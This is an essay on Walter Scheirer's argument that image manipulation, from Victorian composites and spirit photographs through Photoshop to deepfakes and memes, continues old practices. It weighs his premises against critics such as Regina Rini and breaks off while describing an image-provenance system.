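# Walter Scheirer on Photoshop and the history of image manipulation

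## Altered photographs from the darkroom to Photoshop

Image manipulation means changing a photograph during or after its making, in a darkroom or with software. Photographers have done it since the 1840s, for portraits, jokes, art, news, advertising and propaganda. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, covers the practice at length in his history of fakery. He argues that people alter pictures today for much the same reasons as they did in the nineteenth century, so AI-generated images deserve less alarm than they have caused.

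Scheirer came to the subject as an engineer in media forensics, the study of how to detect whether and how an image or recording has been altered. According to the University of Notre Dame, he and his colleague Tim Weninger are working on an early warning system for manipulated images, disinformation and deepfakes (video, images or audio of a person made or altered with AI to look or sound real). His view of fakes is fairly relaxed, even though his job is partly to catch them. His book *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (2023) covers the period from the invention of the camera to recent AI and follows four groups of people: computer hackers, digital artists, media-forensics specialists and AI researchers. Its third chapter deals with manipulation in the darkroom and on the computer.

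Scheirer states the thesis most directly in a summary of the book, *The Strange History—and Even Stranger Future—of Digital Deception*, where he writes that the objectives of photographic manipulation "have remained largely the same since the camera first appeared ..." He also thinks that how viewers receive an edited picture matters more than the tool used to edit it. He draws on the documentary filmmaker Errol Morris, who argued that a photograph is neither true nor false in itself and becomes one or the other only through what people say or ask about it. In *Photoshop Fantasies*, Scheirer claims more modestly that people have sometimes altered photographs as creative expression, with no dishonest intent.

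The purposes of altering pictures seem to have changed much less than how many people can alter them and how quickly.

Fineman (2012) made the same case before Scheirer in *Faking It*, the catalogue of an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, arguing that nearly every kind of manipulation now associated with Photoshop existed before computers. Adobe, which sells Photoshop, sponsored the exhibition and had an obvious interest in that message. But the argument rests on the pictures themselves, and the museum displayed about two hundred of them.

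### A drowned man and a catalogue of effects

Scheirer's history begins in the 1840s, when, he writes, the inventor of one of the first film cameras staged the first fake photograph. Scheirer does not name the inventor in his summary, but the description fits Hippolyte Bayard, a civil servant at the Ministry of Finance in Paris who had devised his own photographic process and felt that the state had passed him over in favour of Louis Daguerre.

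Migdol (2024), in *The 19th-Century Selfie Pioneer*, an article for the Getty Museum, describes how Bayard photographed himself in about October 1840 slumped over with his eyes closed, partly covered by a sheet, as though dead. He made three versions, changing the pose and the props. On the back of the last he wrote that the viewer was looking at the corpse of M. Bayard, who had drowned himself because the government had given so much to Daguerre and could do nothing for him. Bayard lived to receive the Legion of Honour in 1863.

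"Film" is a loose word for this picture, which is a direct positive print made without a negative. More importantly, Bayard did not alter it. The camera recorded a man sitting still with his eyes shut, and the falsehood was in the caption. The *Drowned Man* therefore illustrates Morris's point very well, but it is a rather awkward first example of image manipulation. Bayard did manipulate an image later, in about 1860, when he joined two negatives so that he appeared to be in conversation with himself.

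Scheirer says that in the decades after the *Drowned Man*, darkroom technicians could offer anything from facial retouching to whimsical photomontages, which join parts of several photographs into one picture. People sitting for professional portraits could order such effects from a catalogue.

The exhibition text of the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Faking It* (2012) traces many of the earliest alterations to the camera's defects. Photographs had no colour, so studios added it with powdered pigment, watercolour and oil paint. Early emulsions, the light-sensitive coatings on the plates, responded much more strongly to blue and violet than to other colours, which left skies blotchy and overexposed. Many landscape photographers therefore took one negative for the land and another for the sky and printed both on one sheet. For group portraits, some photographers posed each person alone and pasted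 the figures together afterwards, which also let them add clients who had missed the sitting. By 1876 people could learn retouching from a manual, Burrows and Colton's *The Art of Retouching*, which included negatives that the reader could detach and print as examples.

The Metropolitan Museum's account confirms that studios sold trick photographs, but it doesn't confirm the printed catalogue, for which Scheirer is the source. From the late 1850s, commercial portrait studios sold pictures of tiny men in stoppered bottles, "polypose" portraits in which the same sitter appeared more than once, and photographs that showed clients with the ghosts of their relatives. By the 1890s, trick photography had become a fad among amateurs, who learned their methods from popular science magazines.

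Hans Rooseboom, who curated a 2026 exhibition of early fakes at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, estimates that about three-quarters of the photographs in the collection were made for entertainment, according to Smithsonian magazine's *We've Been Manipulating Images Since the Invention of Photography*. The figure supports Scheirer's case, but a museum's holdings depend on what people kept and what curators wanted, and a deception that nobody noticed would not be exhibited as a fake.

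### Joining negatives

A photographer can make a composite using only the process for printing a glass negative. The negative is dark where the scene was bright and clear where the scene was dark. The photographer lays it on light-sensitive paper and puts both in the sun. Light passes through the clear parts and darkens the paper beneath, while anything that blocks the light leaves the paper white.

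The English photographer Henry Peach Robinson explained his procedure to the Photographic Society of Scotland in March 1860. To place figures in a landscape, Robinson, in *On Printing Photographic Pictures from Several Negatives*, worked roughly as follows:

1. He photographed the figures, with a patch of foreground, on one plate and the landscape on another.
2. He made a paper print of the figures and cut them out, foreground included.
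3. He pasted this cut-out onto the landscape negative and printed it. The paper blocked the light and left a white gap in the shape of the figures.
4. He covered the figure negative everywhere except at the figures, laid the half-finished print on it, and exposed it again, so that the figures filled the gap.

Alignment was the delicate part. Robinson sometimes ran a needle through the print at a recognisable spot, such as the angle where a figure met the bank, and rested its point on the same spot of the second negative. He then matched another spot some distance away. Once those two points lined up, all the others did too. Another way was to set a lamp under the glass and look through both layers at once.

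Robinson made *Fading Away* from five negatives, placing the joins in unimportant areas where he could hide them. For *Ophelia* he took the head from one model and the body from another, and overlapped the shaded edges of the two negatives. Oscar Rejlander, whom Robinson credited with first making the method work, combined more than thirty negatives in his allegory of vice and virtue, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Two Ways of Life*. The work took more than a month, according to Photofocus.

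Robinson thought the mechanical side trivial. "All my composition pictures are printed by boys," he told his audience. The hard part for him was choosing a subject and training the models. The principal sitter in *Fading Away* had practised her expressions for three years.

### Putting a ghost on the plate

Spirit photographs show a sitter with a faint second figure nearby, supposedly someone dead. Photographers usually made them by double exposure, exposing the same plate or film twice so that two images overlapped. In Nautilus' *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023), Scheirer described how the photographer took the client's portrait and then exposed the same film to an old photograph of the lost relative, who appeared as an apparition.

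*Photographic Amusements*, a hobbyists' handbook from 1896 that was still in print a generation later, gives a fuller recipe (Woodbury and Fraprie, 1922). In a darkened room, the photographer first poses a draped figure as the ghost against a dark background, lights it with magnesium, and either throws it out of focus or hangs fine muslin close to the lens. The background sends hardly any light to the camera, so most of the plate stays almost unexposed. The photographer doesn't develop the plate yet, so the ghost remains a latent image, present in the emulsion but invisible. When the client arrives, the photographer takes an ordinary portrait on the same plate and then develops it, and both figures appear. The ghost looks transparent because the second exposure adds the room behind it to the same part of the plate.

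Blur helped spirit photographers' business because, as Woodbury and Fraprie observe, a client finds it harder to deny the likeness when the spirit is less distinct.

They also pass on a method that needs no second exposure in the camera. The photographer prints the ghost's negative for half a minute through the back of its glass, which softens the image, then prints the sitter's negative on the same paper for two minutes. A studio could keep sheets with different ghosts ready.

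The first ghosts in photographs may have been accidents. Photographers cleaned and recoated old glass plates, and if a plate wasn't fully cleaned, its earlier sitter could reappear in the new picture. In *The Case Against Spirit Photographs*, Patrick and Smith (1921) think this is probably how William Mumler, a Boston engraver who was later tried for fraud over his spirit portraits, got his first one. The physicist David Brewster had already proposed in 1856 that photographers make see-through figures for amusement, according to *Do You Believe?* from the American Museum of Photography.

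Others used the same technique to take money from the bereaved. Patrick and Smith tell of Buguet, a Paris photographer who confessed at his trial in 1875 that all his spirit photographs were double exposures. At first his assistants posed as the dead. The same faces kept coming back, so he switched to a dummy and a stock of cardboard heads, which the police found in his studio. He got a year in prison. If the aims of manipulation have lasted since the nineteenth century, as Scheirer says, they include fraud as well as humor.

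Double exposure also left traces. Beattie, a professional photographer from Clifton in England, was doing media forensics about a century before it involved computers. He noticed that in pictures by the spirit photographer Hudson, the background showed through the living sitters as well as the ghosts. Two exposures had recorded two sets of furnishings. In at least one picture, somebody had clumsily tried to retouch away a carpet pattern that ran across the sitter's legs.

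### Photoshop

Thomas Knoll, who wrote the first version of Photoshop, was a doctoral student in computer vision at the University of Michigan. *Power to the pixel* (University of Michigan, 2017) connects the program with his research on factory robots that had to deal with a bin of jumbled parts, and dates the story from 1988. *Adobe Photoshop Source Code* (Shustek, 2013) dates his work on a program to display and modify digital images to 1987, which agrees with the account he and his brother John give in *John and Thomas Knoll Share the Origin Story of Photoshop* (ILM, 2025).

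That program, Display, showed greyscale pictures on the black-and-white screen of a Macintosh Plus. Knoll's brother John, who worked at the film-effects company Industrial Light & Magic, pressed him to turn it into an image editor. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Adobe Photoshop 2.0/2.5*, Thomas wrote the main code and John wrote plug-ins. They wanted to call it ImagePro, but someone else had the name. The scanner manufacturer Barneyscan shipped about 200 copies with its machines, according to The Digital Story's *History of Photoshop* (2000). The two histories give different years for Adobe's licence, 1988 and 1989, perhaps because a first agreement came before the contract. Adobe released Photoshop 1.0 on 19 February 1990.

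Scheirer is interested in who used Photoshop. In his book, he quotes Edward Delp, an engineer who taught at Michigan, as saying that people now worry about political fakes on social media, but "the fashion and advertising industries were using Photoshop to change photos from day one." Asked about the remark in an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Scheirer agreed and said the public has had a very long time to get used to digitally altered pictures. He added that complaints about fashion images and body ideals had never caught on as political worries have, though he sees the same issue in both.

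Delp was well placed to know, but the interviewer's description of him as Knoll's academic adviser needs a qualification, because he was not on the Michigan faculty when Photoshop started. Purdue University's *Brief Professional Biography of Edward J. Delp* dates his move from Michigan to Purdue to August 1984, about three years before Knoll began work on Photoshop. He may well have advised Knoll when Knoll was a younger student.

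Delp's "day one" also simplifies the history a little, though Scheirer's point about commercial use stands. According to the Metropolitan Museum's chronology, Adobe first marketed the program to graphic designers. Commercial photographers came next, then artists and photojournalists, and millions of others followed when consumer digital cameras arrived in the late 1990s. Delp's date is also too late in one respect, because newspapers, magazines and advertising firms had been altering photographs on earlier computer systems since the early 1980s, and fashion and magazine pictures had been creatively manipulated long before that.

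### What the software replaced

Robinson's paper cut-outs correspond to layers and masks in Photoshop. A layer is a separate image stacked on top of another, and a mask marks which parts of it to show. Layers arrived only with version 3.0 in 1994. Before that, a pasted piece merged with the picture beneath it as soon as the user deselected it.

Photoshop users can imitate double exposure by making one layer partly transparent. If the user sets a ghost layer to 30 per cent opacity, the program computes each point of the result as 0.3 times the ghost plus 0.7 times the portrait. The match is not exact, because a photographic plate adds the two exposures instead of averaging them, but the ghost is just as see-through. The user can also make the ghost fainter after seeing it, whereas Buguet had to guess his exposures in advance.

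Retouching changed least in character between the darkroom and Photoshop. Victorian retouchers worked over blemishes on the negative by hand, while Photoshop users cover them with a cloning tool that copies nearby skin.

Scheirer acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that fakery now takes less skill and effort than it used to. The claim about skill is less clear, at least for composites, because joining the negatives was already simple enough for Robinson to leave to boys. But they had to line up and expose every print afresh, and the negatives of *Fading Away* gave only about two hundred prints before damp ruined them. A digital composite only has to be made once, and every copy of the file is identical.

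Photoshop saved time and money. A user who donated a copy to Museums Victoria in Australia recalled doing in minutes what had taken a retoucher, a photo lab, a scanner operator, a combiner and a proofer days or weeks. Many of those changes had cost too much before. According to lecture slides from the University of California Santa Barbara (2025), Photoshop cost $895 at launch, while work on a Scitex, an earlier professional system, cost $300 an hour. The program therefore cost about as much as three hours of Scitex time, not counting the computer to run it on. The donor also noticed that many clients came to believe Photoshop could do absolutely anything immediately.

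## The fears that met each new tool

Scheirer thinks alarm about fakes recurs whenever a new technology arrives. In *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, a profile for Notre Dame's magazine from around the time of the book, Beasley adds that people were phobic about Photoshop in the 1990s and that such fears largely fizzled out when the catastrophe didn't come. The wording is Beasley's, but it fits Scheirer's argument.

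The cycle is much older than Photoshop. Since 1869, some fears have faded because they were groundless and others because people took precautions.

### Mumler in court

In 1869 New York's city marshal charged the spirit photographer William Mumler with fraud, after a reporter complained at City Hall. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future of Deepfake*, the showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and showed the court a fake spirit photograph of himself. The picture showed that a spirit photograph could be faked, but it didn't prove that Mumler had faked his. Sceptics who had followed Mumler into his darkroom hadn't worked out his method. The judge let him go because the prosecution had not proved trickery.

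The charge concerned the customers, but the New York World saw a wider danger. On 4 May 1869 it asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023) quotes the column in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. The columnist imagined a picture of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace, and worried that such pictures could damage private reputations and confuse future historians, much as people now worry about deepfakes.

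Trust in photographs did not collapse. According to the American Museum of Photography, a legal scholar wrote in the same year that the human brain did nothing to affect a photograph's truthfulness, and courts accepted photographs for identifying people and comparing handwriting. Mumler kept working, and later took a photograph of Mary Todd Lincoln that appeared to show her husband's ghost. Peter Manseau, who wrote a book about the trial, told Smithsonian magazine that he can't be sure how many people believed in such pictures, but he thinks many took comfort in them without taking them literally.

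The public gradually learned how photographs could be faked. When Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for two girls' photographs of fairies in 1920, newspapers mocked him, and in 1922 one asked in a headline whether he had gone crazy.

### The Tribune's verdict

In 1897 the New-York Tribune said that the saying "photographs do not lie" must "join the growing host of exploded notions." PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) reprints the passage, in which the writer concedes that the saying may have been true when photography was new. But by 1897 photographers had been retouching and combining pictures for about half a century. The critics of 1990 also placed the age of honest photographs just before their own time.

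The Tribune complained in particular that retouchers flattered the vain. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* describes worse abuses, citing an 1891 report that Chicago police had arrested a gang for selling fake nudes of society women and a 1905 report of a gang that used indecent trick photographs for blackmail.

Politicians acted only when the fakes involved a president. In 1911 shops in Washington sold tourists fake pictures of themselves beside President Taft, until a US attorney ordered them to stop. A year later the authorities found a similar picture on a fugitive wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on 29 July 1912. Anyone who made or showed a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of a person without permission would have faced up to six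 months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000.

The magazine American Photography called the bill indefensible because it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmailing lawsuits. The Senate apparently never voted on it. Freethink notes that the bill's defenders did not mention the women targeted by blackmailers, and argues that the bill was too broad because it addressed speculative harms instead of proven ones. In September 1912 the Tribune itself printed fake pictures of the three presidential candidates riding an elephant, a donkey and a moose, as a joke.

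Newspaper photography became more honest, though not because of any law. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) traces the word "fake" through the trade press from about 1885 to 1910. Reporters first used it cheerfully for the colourful details they invented, then stopped inventing them, at least officially, as fact-centred reporting became the mark of a professional. Some commercial photographers then proudly adopted the word for their retouching. The article's title comes from a speech one of them gave to colleagues in 1902, reportedly to great applause. News photographers, then a new occupation, sided with the reporters and sold their pictures on the claim that they had been at the scene and had recorded what was there.

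Tucher attributes this change to professional ambition, a wider taste for realism and better cameras. Public alarm plays little part in her account, so the episode is only weak evidence that fear of fakes produced the rule against them.

### The warnings of 1990

The link between fear and rules is clearer for computers. In 1982 National Geographic used a Scitex system to move the pyramids at Giza closer together in its cover photo. In 1985 the magazine Whole Earth Review put a faked flying saucer on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence of anything.

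In *Photographs that lie*, Lasica (1989) collected similar warnings from newsrooms. He wrote that the 1980s were becoming the last decade in which photographs could count as evidence. George Wedding, director of photography at the Sacramento Bee, thought photographs might no longer be records of fact in three or four years.

Photoshop appeared on national television in February 1990, the month of its release. Deborah Norville told viewers of NBC's Today show that technology made it difficult, "maybe even impossible, to tell what's real and what's not," according to The Signal's *We've been here before*. On the show, Adobe's art director, Russell Preston Brown, inserted himself into a photograph of Ronald and Nancy Reagan and cheerfully called his demonstration most unethical. The other guest, Fred Ritchin, author of a new book on the coming revolution in photography, warned that if the media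 started doing what Brown was doing, the public would begin to disbelieve photographs in general.

Wedding's dated prediction was wrong, while Ritchin's warning depended on a condition that most news organisations made sure was not met. By 1989, Lasica reports, most newspapers already forbade retouching news photographs, so editors mainly had to extend a darkroom rule to electronic retouching. The Asbury Park Press in New Jersey banned electronic tampering with news photographs after one of its editors removed a man from a picture and filled the gap with cloned wall. National Geographic's associate art director promised the magazine would never again shift one of the Seven Wonders of the World. He said even small changes had diluted its credibility, which is more or less Ritchin's argument.

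Press photographers now work under written codes of ethics. The Canadian Press, a news agency, forbids altering the content of photographs and requires them to show what the photographer saw, and The Signal reports similar rules at the Associated Press, Reuters and World Press Photo. News organizations have enforced such rules. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired Brian Walski for combining two of his photographs from the war in Iraq. In 2006 Reuters dropped Adnan Hajj, a freelancer who had darkened and added smoke in a photograph of Beirut, and withdrew all his pictures.

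The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, thinks digital editing brought no catastrophe because such punishments let people keep trusting photographs in fields where manipulation is unprofessional. But in the introduction to *Faking It*, excerpted by The Marginalian (2012), Fineman wrote that digital tools had brought a loss of faith in photography as an accurate record. Neither offers measurements, but both could be right if people doubt photographs in general and still believe the ones in their newspaper.

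### Retouched bodies

The newsroom rules did not cover fashion photographs. Editors in the 1980s distinguished documentary photographs, which were supposed to record real events, from conceptual ones, such as studio shots of models. They accepted fine-tuning in conceptual pictures because these were already staged.

This may help explain why, as Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum, the worry about body ideals caught on less than the political one. News photographers had their credibility to protect, while magazines and advertisers had good reason to keep retouching. The worry about body ideals was hardly new, since the Tribune had already made a similar complaint about vain sitters.

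Not everyone shares Scheirer's impression. In *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, a 2025 essay for The Nation, Barrie, an artist who teaches photography at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, recalls that people in the 2000s talked a great deal about airbrushed celebrities and less about the collapse of photographic truth. The two may be thinking of different years. Scheirer was speaking in 2023, after several years of argument about online disinformation.

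### Kerry and Fonda

Lasica had asked what a newspaper should do if a photograph turned up of Kitty Dukakis, whose husband was running for president, burning an American flag as a student. Something very similar happened in 2004 to John Kerry, a Vietnam veteran and that year's Democratic presidential candidate. A conservative website posted a picture that seemed to show him sharing a stage around 1970 with Jane Fonda, an actress many conservatives hated for opposing the war. Someone had made it by combining two photographs.

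According to Barrie, the broadcasters Rush Limbaugh and Sean Hannity seized on the picture, and the New York Times ran an article about it and conservatives' search for a link between the two people it showed. About a week later, the picture was exposed as a composite. The forger had also added a fake Associated Press credit, taking advantage of the trust the agency had earned through its rules.

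Nobody seems to have shown that the picture changed any votes, but an older composite may have. In 1950 Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland lost his seat after opponents circulated a faked photograph of him listening to the Communist leader Earl Browder. Steinbauer, writing in American Heritage, blames the photograph for the defeat, though one picture rarely decides an election. The fear of political fakes was at least reasonable, and it didn't depend on computers.

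### Deepfakes

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that people were using machine learning to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. They gathered on Reddit, where a user called "deepfakes" gave away software to do it. Reddit soon banned the group. Rini (2020) reports in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the security company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes online in summer 2019, 96 per cent of them pornographic.

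Most commentators worried about politics instead. In 2018, headline writers asked whether deepfakes would destroy democracy. The philosopher Don Fallis told Axios, in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), that once fakes were cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be no better as evidence than drawings. In January 2020, Facebook announced a ban on deepfakes that exempted parody and satire.

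Five years after the first reports, Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) concluded that the fears about politicians had come to little, a judgment that applies to the tools of the time. Deepfakes of Presidents Zelensky and Putin had appeared during the war in Ukraine, but they were so crude that hardly anyone could have believed them.

It also leaves out much of the damage. Noelle Martin, an Australian law graduate who campaigned against online harassment, found a deepfake of herself that she believed was meant to shame her into silence. A fake of this kind can do harm without fooling anyone. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked for a sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, reasoning that everyone would know it was fake but his reputation would still be ruined. The fear did not fade for women like Martin. As in 1912, the public debate was mostly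 about politicians, although much of the proven harm was to women.

### Rini's backstop

Regina Rini makes the main philosophical case for alarm. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) disputes her argument but calls it the most detailed defence of the pessimistic view.

Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what other people tell them. Rini thinks audio and video recordings act as a backstop for it. They correct false testimony, as the White House tapes did after Richard Nixon had denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up. They also discourage false testimony, because anyone who talks about a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini considers this deterrent more important than the correction.

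Deepfakes could make recordings a weaker deterrent to lying even if they deceive nobody. After a few public quarrels over whether a recording is real, anyone caught on tape can plausibly say the recording is fake. An early example came from Gabon in late 2018, when opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had had a stroke, claimed that a video of him was machine-made. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

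One objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for decades and still rely on testimony. Rini replies that video grips people more than still pictures do. Forgers using machine learning could also respond quickly when someone challenges a video. When Donald Trump's campaign manager was accused in 2016 of grabbing a reporter, journalists settled the matter with two videos from different angles. A second video would prove little if anyone could fake one overnight. Forgers could also release so many contradictory fakes that people stop trusting any source.

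Her last reply is the most relevant to Scheirer's history. She suggests that people have also used video to check photographs, asking to see the video when a photograph looks doubtful. If so, society may have coped with Photoshop partly because video was still hard to fake, and that success is weak evidence of what will happen when video becomes easy to fake too.

The Cardiff University essay uses the history of photography to argue against Rini. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors in staged atrocities, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and sold the results as records of events. American illustrated newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s and 1890s. Rini's account implies that readers should have come to trust a picture only as much as they trusted its maker. Instead, photographers argued among themselves about faking and worked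 out the rules of photojournalism.

Habgood-Coote develops the theory behind this reply. Viewers have always depended on the people who take, edit and publish photographs and on the rules those people follow, so looking at a photograph was never quite like seeing the event. Some people have always broken those rules, and people who make deceptive deepfakes break them too. Such deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

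The reply partly answers Rini's point about video, since news photographers earned their reputation when hardly anyone could check a still picture against a film. But the essay relies on Tucher for its history, and Tucher says that photographs were nearly invisible in the mass daily press of the 1880s and 1890s, partly because many readers and editors preferred engravings. Readers therefore had little trust in news photographs to lose. The period shows that a profession can build trust in a medium full of fakes, but it is a poor test of Rini's question, which is whether trust can survive a flood of fakes after people have come to depend on it.

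### What people learned from Photoshop

Barrie doubts that the public learned much from the Photoshop years. In 2004 people fell for a faked photograph of Kerry and Fonda, and in 2024 they fell for one altered to show Secret Service agents smiling after the attempt on Donald Trump's life. She suggests that the panic over Photoshop died down because people tried the program, found good fakes hard to make and concluded that there would never be many. Meanwhile American schools concentrated on subjects with standardised tests and taught little about how to read images.

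Barrie can't show from two incidents that visual literacy didn't improve over twenty years, and she has no figures from before and after. Her explanation is still a problem for Scheirer, who is reassured by the public's long familiarity with edited pictures, because people can get used to fakes without getting better at spotting them. If the fear faded because good fakes were difficult to make, it could reasonably return once they became easy to make.

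The professional rules have held up better. In March 2024 news agencies noticed signs of editing in a family portrait released by Kensington Palace and told newspapers to withdraw it, and the Princess of Wales apologised. The Conversation (2024) took this as evidence that journalism already has the means to deal with manipulated pictures. That is true only for pictures that pass through a news agency. The Kerry composite started on a partisan website, and the smiling agents spread online.

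## What Scheirer concludes about AI-generated images

Scheirer writes mostly about pictures of this kind, which reach people online without passing an editor. Dent (2024), in *Internet Imagination Running Amok*, a review of the book, quotes a line from its last chapter to the effect that people have less to fear from fake things on the internet than they might have assumed. Scheirer makes his case in the book and in several interviews, and it comes down to five premises:

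1. A photograph is true or false only in relation to a claim that somebody makes about it.
2. People who alter photographs usually want viewers to notice.
3. A perfect fake (one that its maker wants people to believe and that they cannot tell from a true record) fails when it shows a public event, because too many people know what happened.
4. Obvious fakes, such as memes, spread further and carry the message better.
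5. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce new images, video or text from patterns in their training data, continue a very old habit of storytelling.

### Pictures and claims

Scheirer takes the first premise from Errol Morris. It applies especially well to pictures that nobody has altered. In 2020 a viral video seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a wire on the presidential debate stage. *Meme Warfare* (Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger, 2021) explained that the wire was a crease in his shirt. A program that looks for altered pixels would have correctly passed the video, but the viewers would still have been wrong about the wire. By the same reasoning, an AI-generated picture of a battle is harmless in a novel but deceives readers if it appears in a news report.

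The premise puts the blame on whoever makes the claim, which seems right, but it gives no reason to expect fewer false claims. A photograph can also mislead without a caption, since most people assume that a camera recorded whatever looks like a photograph. The people who spread the Biden video needed a shirt crease that could pass for a wire, but with a generative model they could have added a wire to the image.

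### The man by the canal

Scheirer's main example for the second premise is Soviet propaganda. Group photographs of the leadership had large gaps where political opponents had stood, and viewers understood that the party had purged those people. In ThinkND's *The New AI, Part 7*, a podcast recorded in March 2025, he explained that the missing person was dead and that viewers knew the government could do the same to them. A seamless alteration would have been a weaker threat because fewer people would have noticed that someone was missing.

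Other Soviet retouching left no gap. In a well-known photograph from 1937, Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police, walks beside Stalin along the Moscow–Volga Canal. After Yezhov's execution in 1940, retouchers removed him and filled his place with water. They probably would not have added the water if they had wanted the public to notice the removal. The new version could still frighten people who remembered the original, but a schoolchild ten years later would have seen only a picture of Stalin by a canal.

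Scheirer says only that people who alter images want viewers to notice "more often than not", which allows for exceptions such as the Yezhov photograph. But he is generalising from the examples that history has preserved, and historians can collect only the alterations that somebody caught. There are also counterexamples from outside dictatorships. According to Cardiff University, the New York Evening Graphic was notorious in the 1920s and 1930s for presenting composites as genuine photographs, and whoever made the Tydings and Kerry pictures didn't want anyone to notice. Scheirer's premise therefore fits memes better than it fits propaganda, which it describes only in part.

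### Zelensky and the Pentagon

The third premise draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about totalitarian governments and called truth "what we cannot change". Scheirer stresses the word "we". If many people saw an event, recorded it and told others about it, a forger has to persuade all of them that they are mistaken.

His example is a deepfake from March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to ask his forces to stand down. The soldiers stayed in their trenches, and Scheirer thinks the video failed because too many people in the war had connections to Zelensky's government and knew he had said no such thing.

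It was also a poor fake. Scheirer counts it among realistic deepfakes, but The New Atlantis calls it cartoonish. Soldiers may have ignored it because of how it looked, so a perfect fake would have been a better test.

The New Atlantis compares the video with a staged bomb attack, an older sort of deception from the same war. People debunked the deepfake within minutes, but the staged attack took a week to disprove, and by then Russia had invaded. The comparison supports Scheirer's view that AI was not the main problem. It also suggests a limit to his premise, because many people could check what Zelensky had said, but hardly anyone could check what had happened at the site of an explosion.

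The Pentagon hoax is a harder case for Scheirer. In spring 2023, a fake photograph seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon, and stock prices briefly fell. Nautilus describes it as the first major case of a viral AI-generated image moving the market. Consistent with the premise, the hoax soon collapsed because many people could see that the Pentagon was not on fire. But prices had already moved, because traders can act before witnesses have time to correct a fake.

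Less than a year later, in the Institute for Social Concerns' *Fake or fiction?* (2024), Scheirer said he had never seen a perfect fake image lead to a crisis. He could fairly reply that a brief market scare isn't a crisis. He could also reply that a fake exposed so quickly was never perfect, but that would make his claim almost impossible to refute, because every known fake has been exposed.

Arendt was less confident than the quotation suggests. It comes from the end of *Truth and Politics* (1967). In the same essay, she noted that Soviet history books had left out Trotsky and warned that constant lying makes people lose their bearings even if they never believe the lies, which is similar to Rini's worry about deepfakes.

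### Memes all the way down

Scheirer came to the fourth premise through his laboratory, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded to find ways of spotting manipulated media. He sent students to collect examples online. Scheirer writes in the book that the examples didn't match the government's idea of the problem. The students found no deepfakes and very few realistic alterations. Nearly all the manipulated political material took the form of memes, which are images or clips that people copy, alter and share, often as a joke or comment.

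Obvious fakes have some practical advantages. A meme doesn't have to survive fact-checking, because nobody presents it as a record of real events, and people who agree with it can change it and pass it on. Beasley reports that Scheirer calls this "participatory fakery". Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that Donald Trump's campaign exploited it in 2016 with images that looked like parody but carried a serious political message. Propagandists now make such material with AI. The Contrarian's *Why the Meme Wars are No Laughing Matter*, an opinion piece from April 2026, quotes the Associated Press as saying that pro-Iran groups had used AI to troll Trump and try to control the story of the war.

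The evidence that obvious fakes are more successful is fairly weak. Scheirer's interviews contain no figures comparing how widely memes and realistic fakes spread, and he infers the success of the Trump images from the success of the campaign. The students' collection is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people looking for fakes will miss those that look completely real.

Whether a fake is obvious also depends on who is looking. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) criticises the treatment of the Irish poor by pretending to recommend eating babies. Scheirer told Nautilus that people still take it literally and are outraged. He also sees a precedent for the QAnon conspiracy movement in the hacker Chris Goggans, who learned that outsiders would pay attention to a sensational fake if it looked plausible to non-experts. Such stories did well because some people believed them, so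 they don't really fit a rule that obvious fakes do best.

### The dangers he does see

Scheirer told the University of Notre Dame that the popularity of obviously fake content concerned him more than perfect fakes did, because a funny meme can still have a dangerous message.

*Meme Warfare*, the 2021 article, applies this to engineering. Despite alarming headlines, deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 presidential election, and Yankoski and colleagues thought cruder manipulations could be far more effective. Social media platforms were developing AI to remove harmful posts, but it mainly analysed text, while much of what people post is photographs, video, audio and memes. Yankoski and colleagues urged work on popular fakes rather than perfect ones, and warned that the necessary systems would be difficult to build.

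Scheirer has described the danger in two different ways. He told Beasley that fakes were often dangerous only when outsiders misunderstood them. But a meme that calls for violence is most dangerous among people who understand it. In his summary of the book, Scheirer says that much of the violent imagery in memes is tongue-in-cheek, and leaves open whether it will make people more responsible or "drag us all to hell."

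### Tracing a picture's ancestors

A tool that only reports whether an image has been altered is little use against a meme, since everyone can already see that it has. It is more useful to know where the parts came from. Provenance analysis means tracing which images an altered picture was made from, and in what order. Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018), in *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, described an automatic system for it that Scheirer helped to develop. One of their examples is a photograph of a man with a shovel, to which somebody had added sharks and a paddle board. The system works roughly as follows:

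1. It picks 5,000 small patches in every image of a large collection and describes each with 64 numbers. Half are simply the most distinctive patches. It chooses the other half so that they don't overlap, which makes it sample plain areas such as skin as well.
2. It does the same with the altered picture and looks for similar patches in the collection. Each match counts as a vote for the image that contains it, so a photograph that supplied only a shark can still collect enough votes.
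3. It sets aside near copies of the altered picture and searches again with the other results. This can turn up relatives of the shark photograph that have nothing in common with the man.
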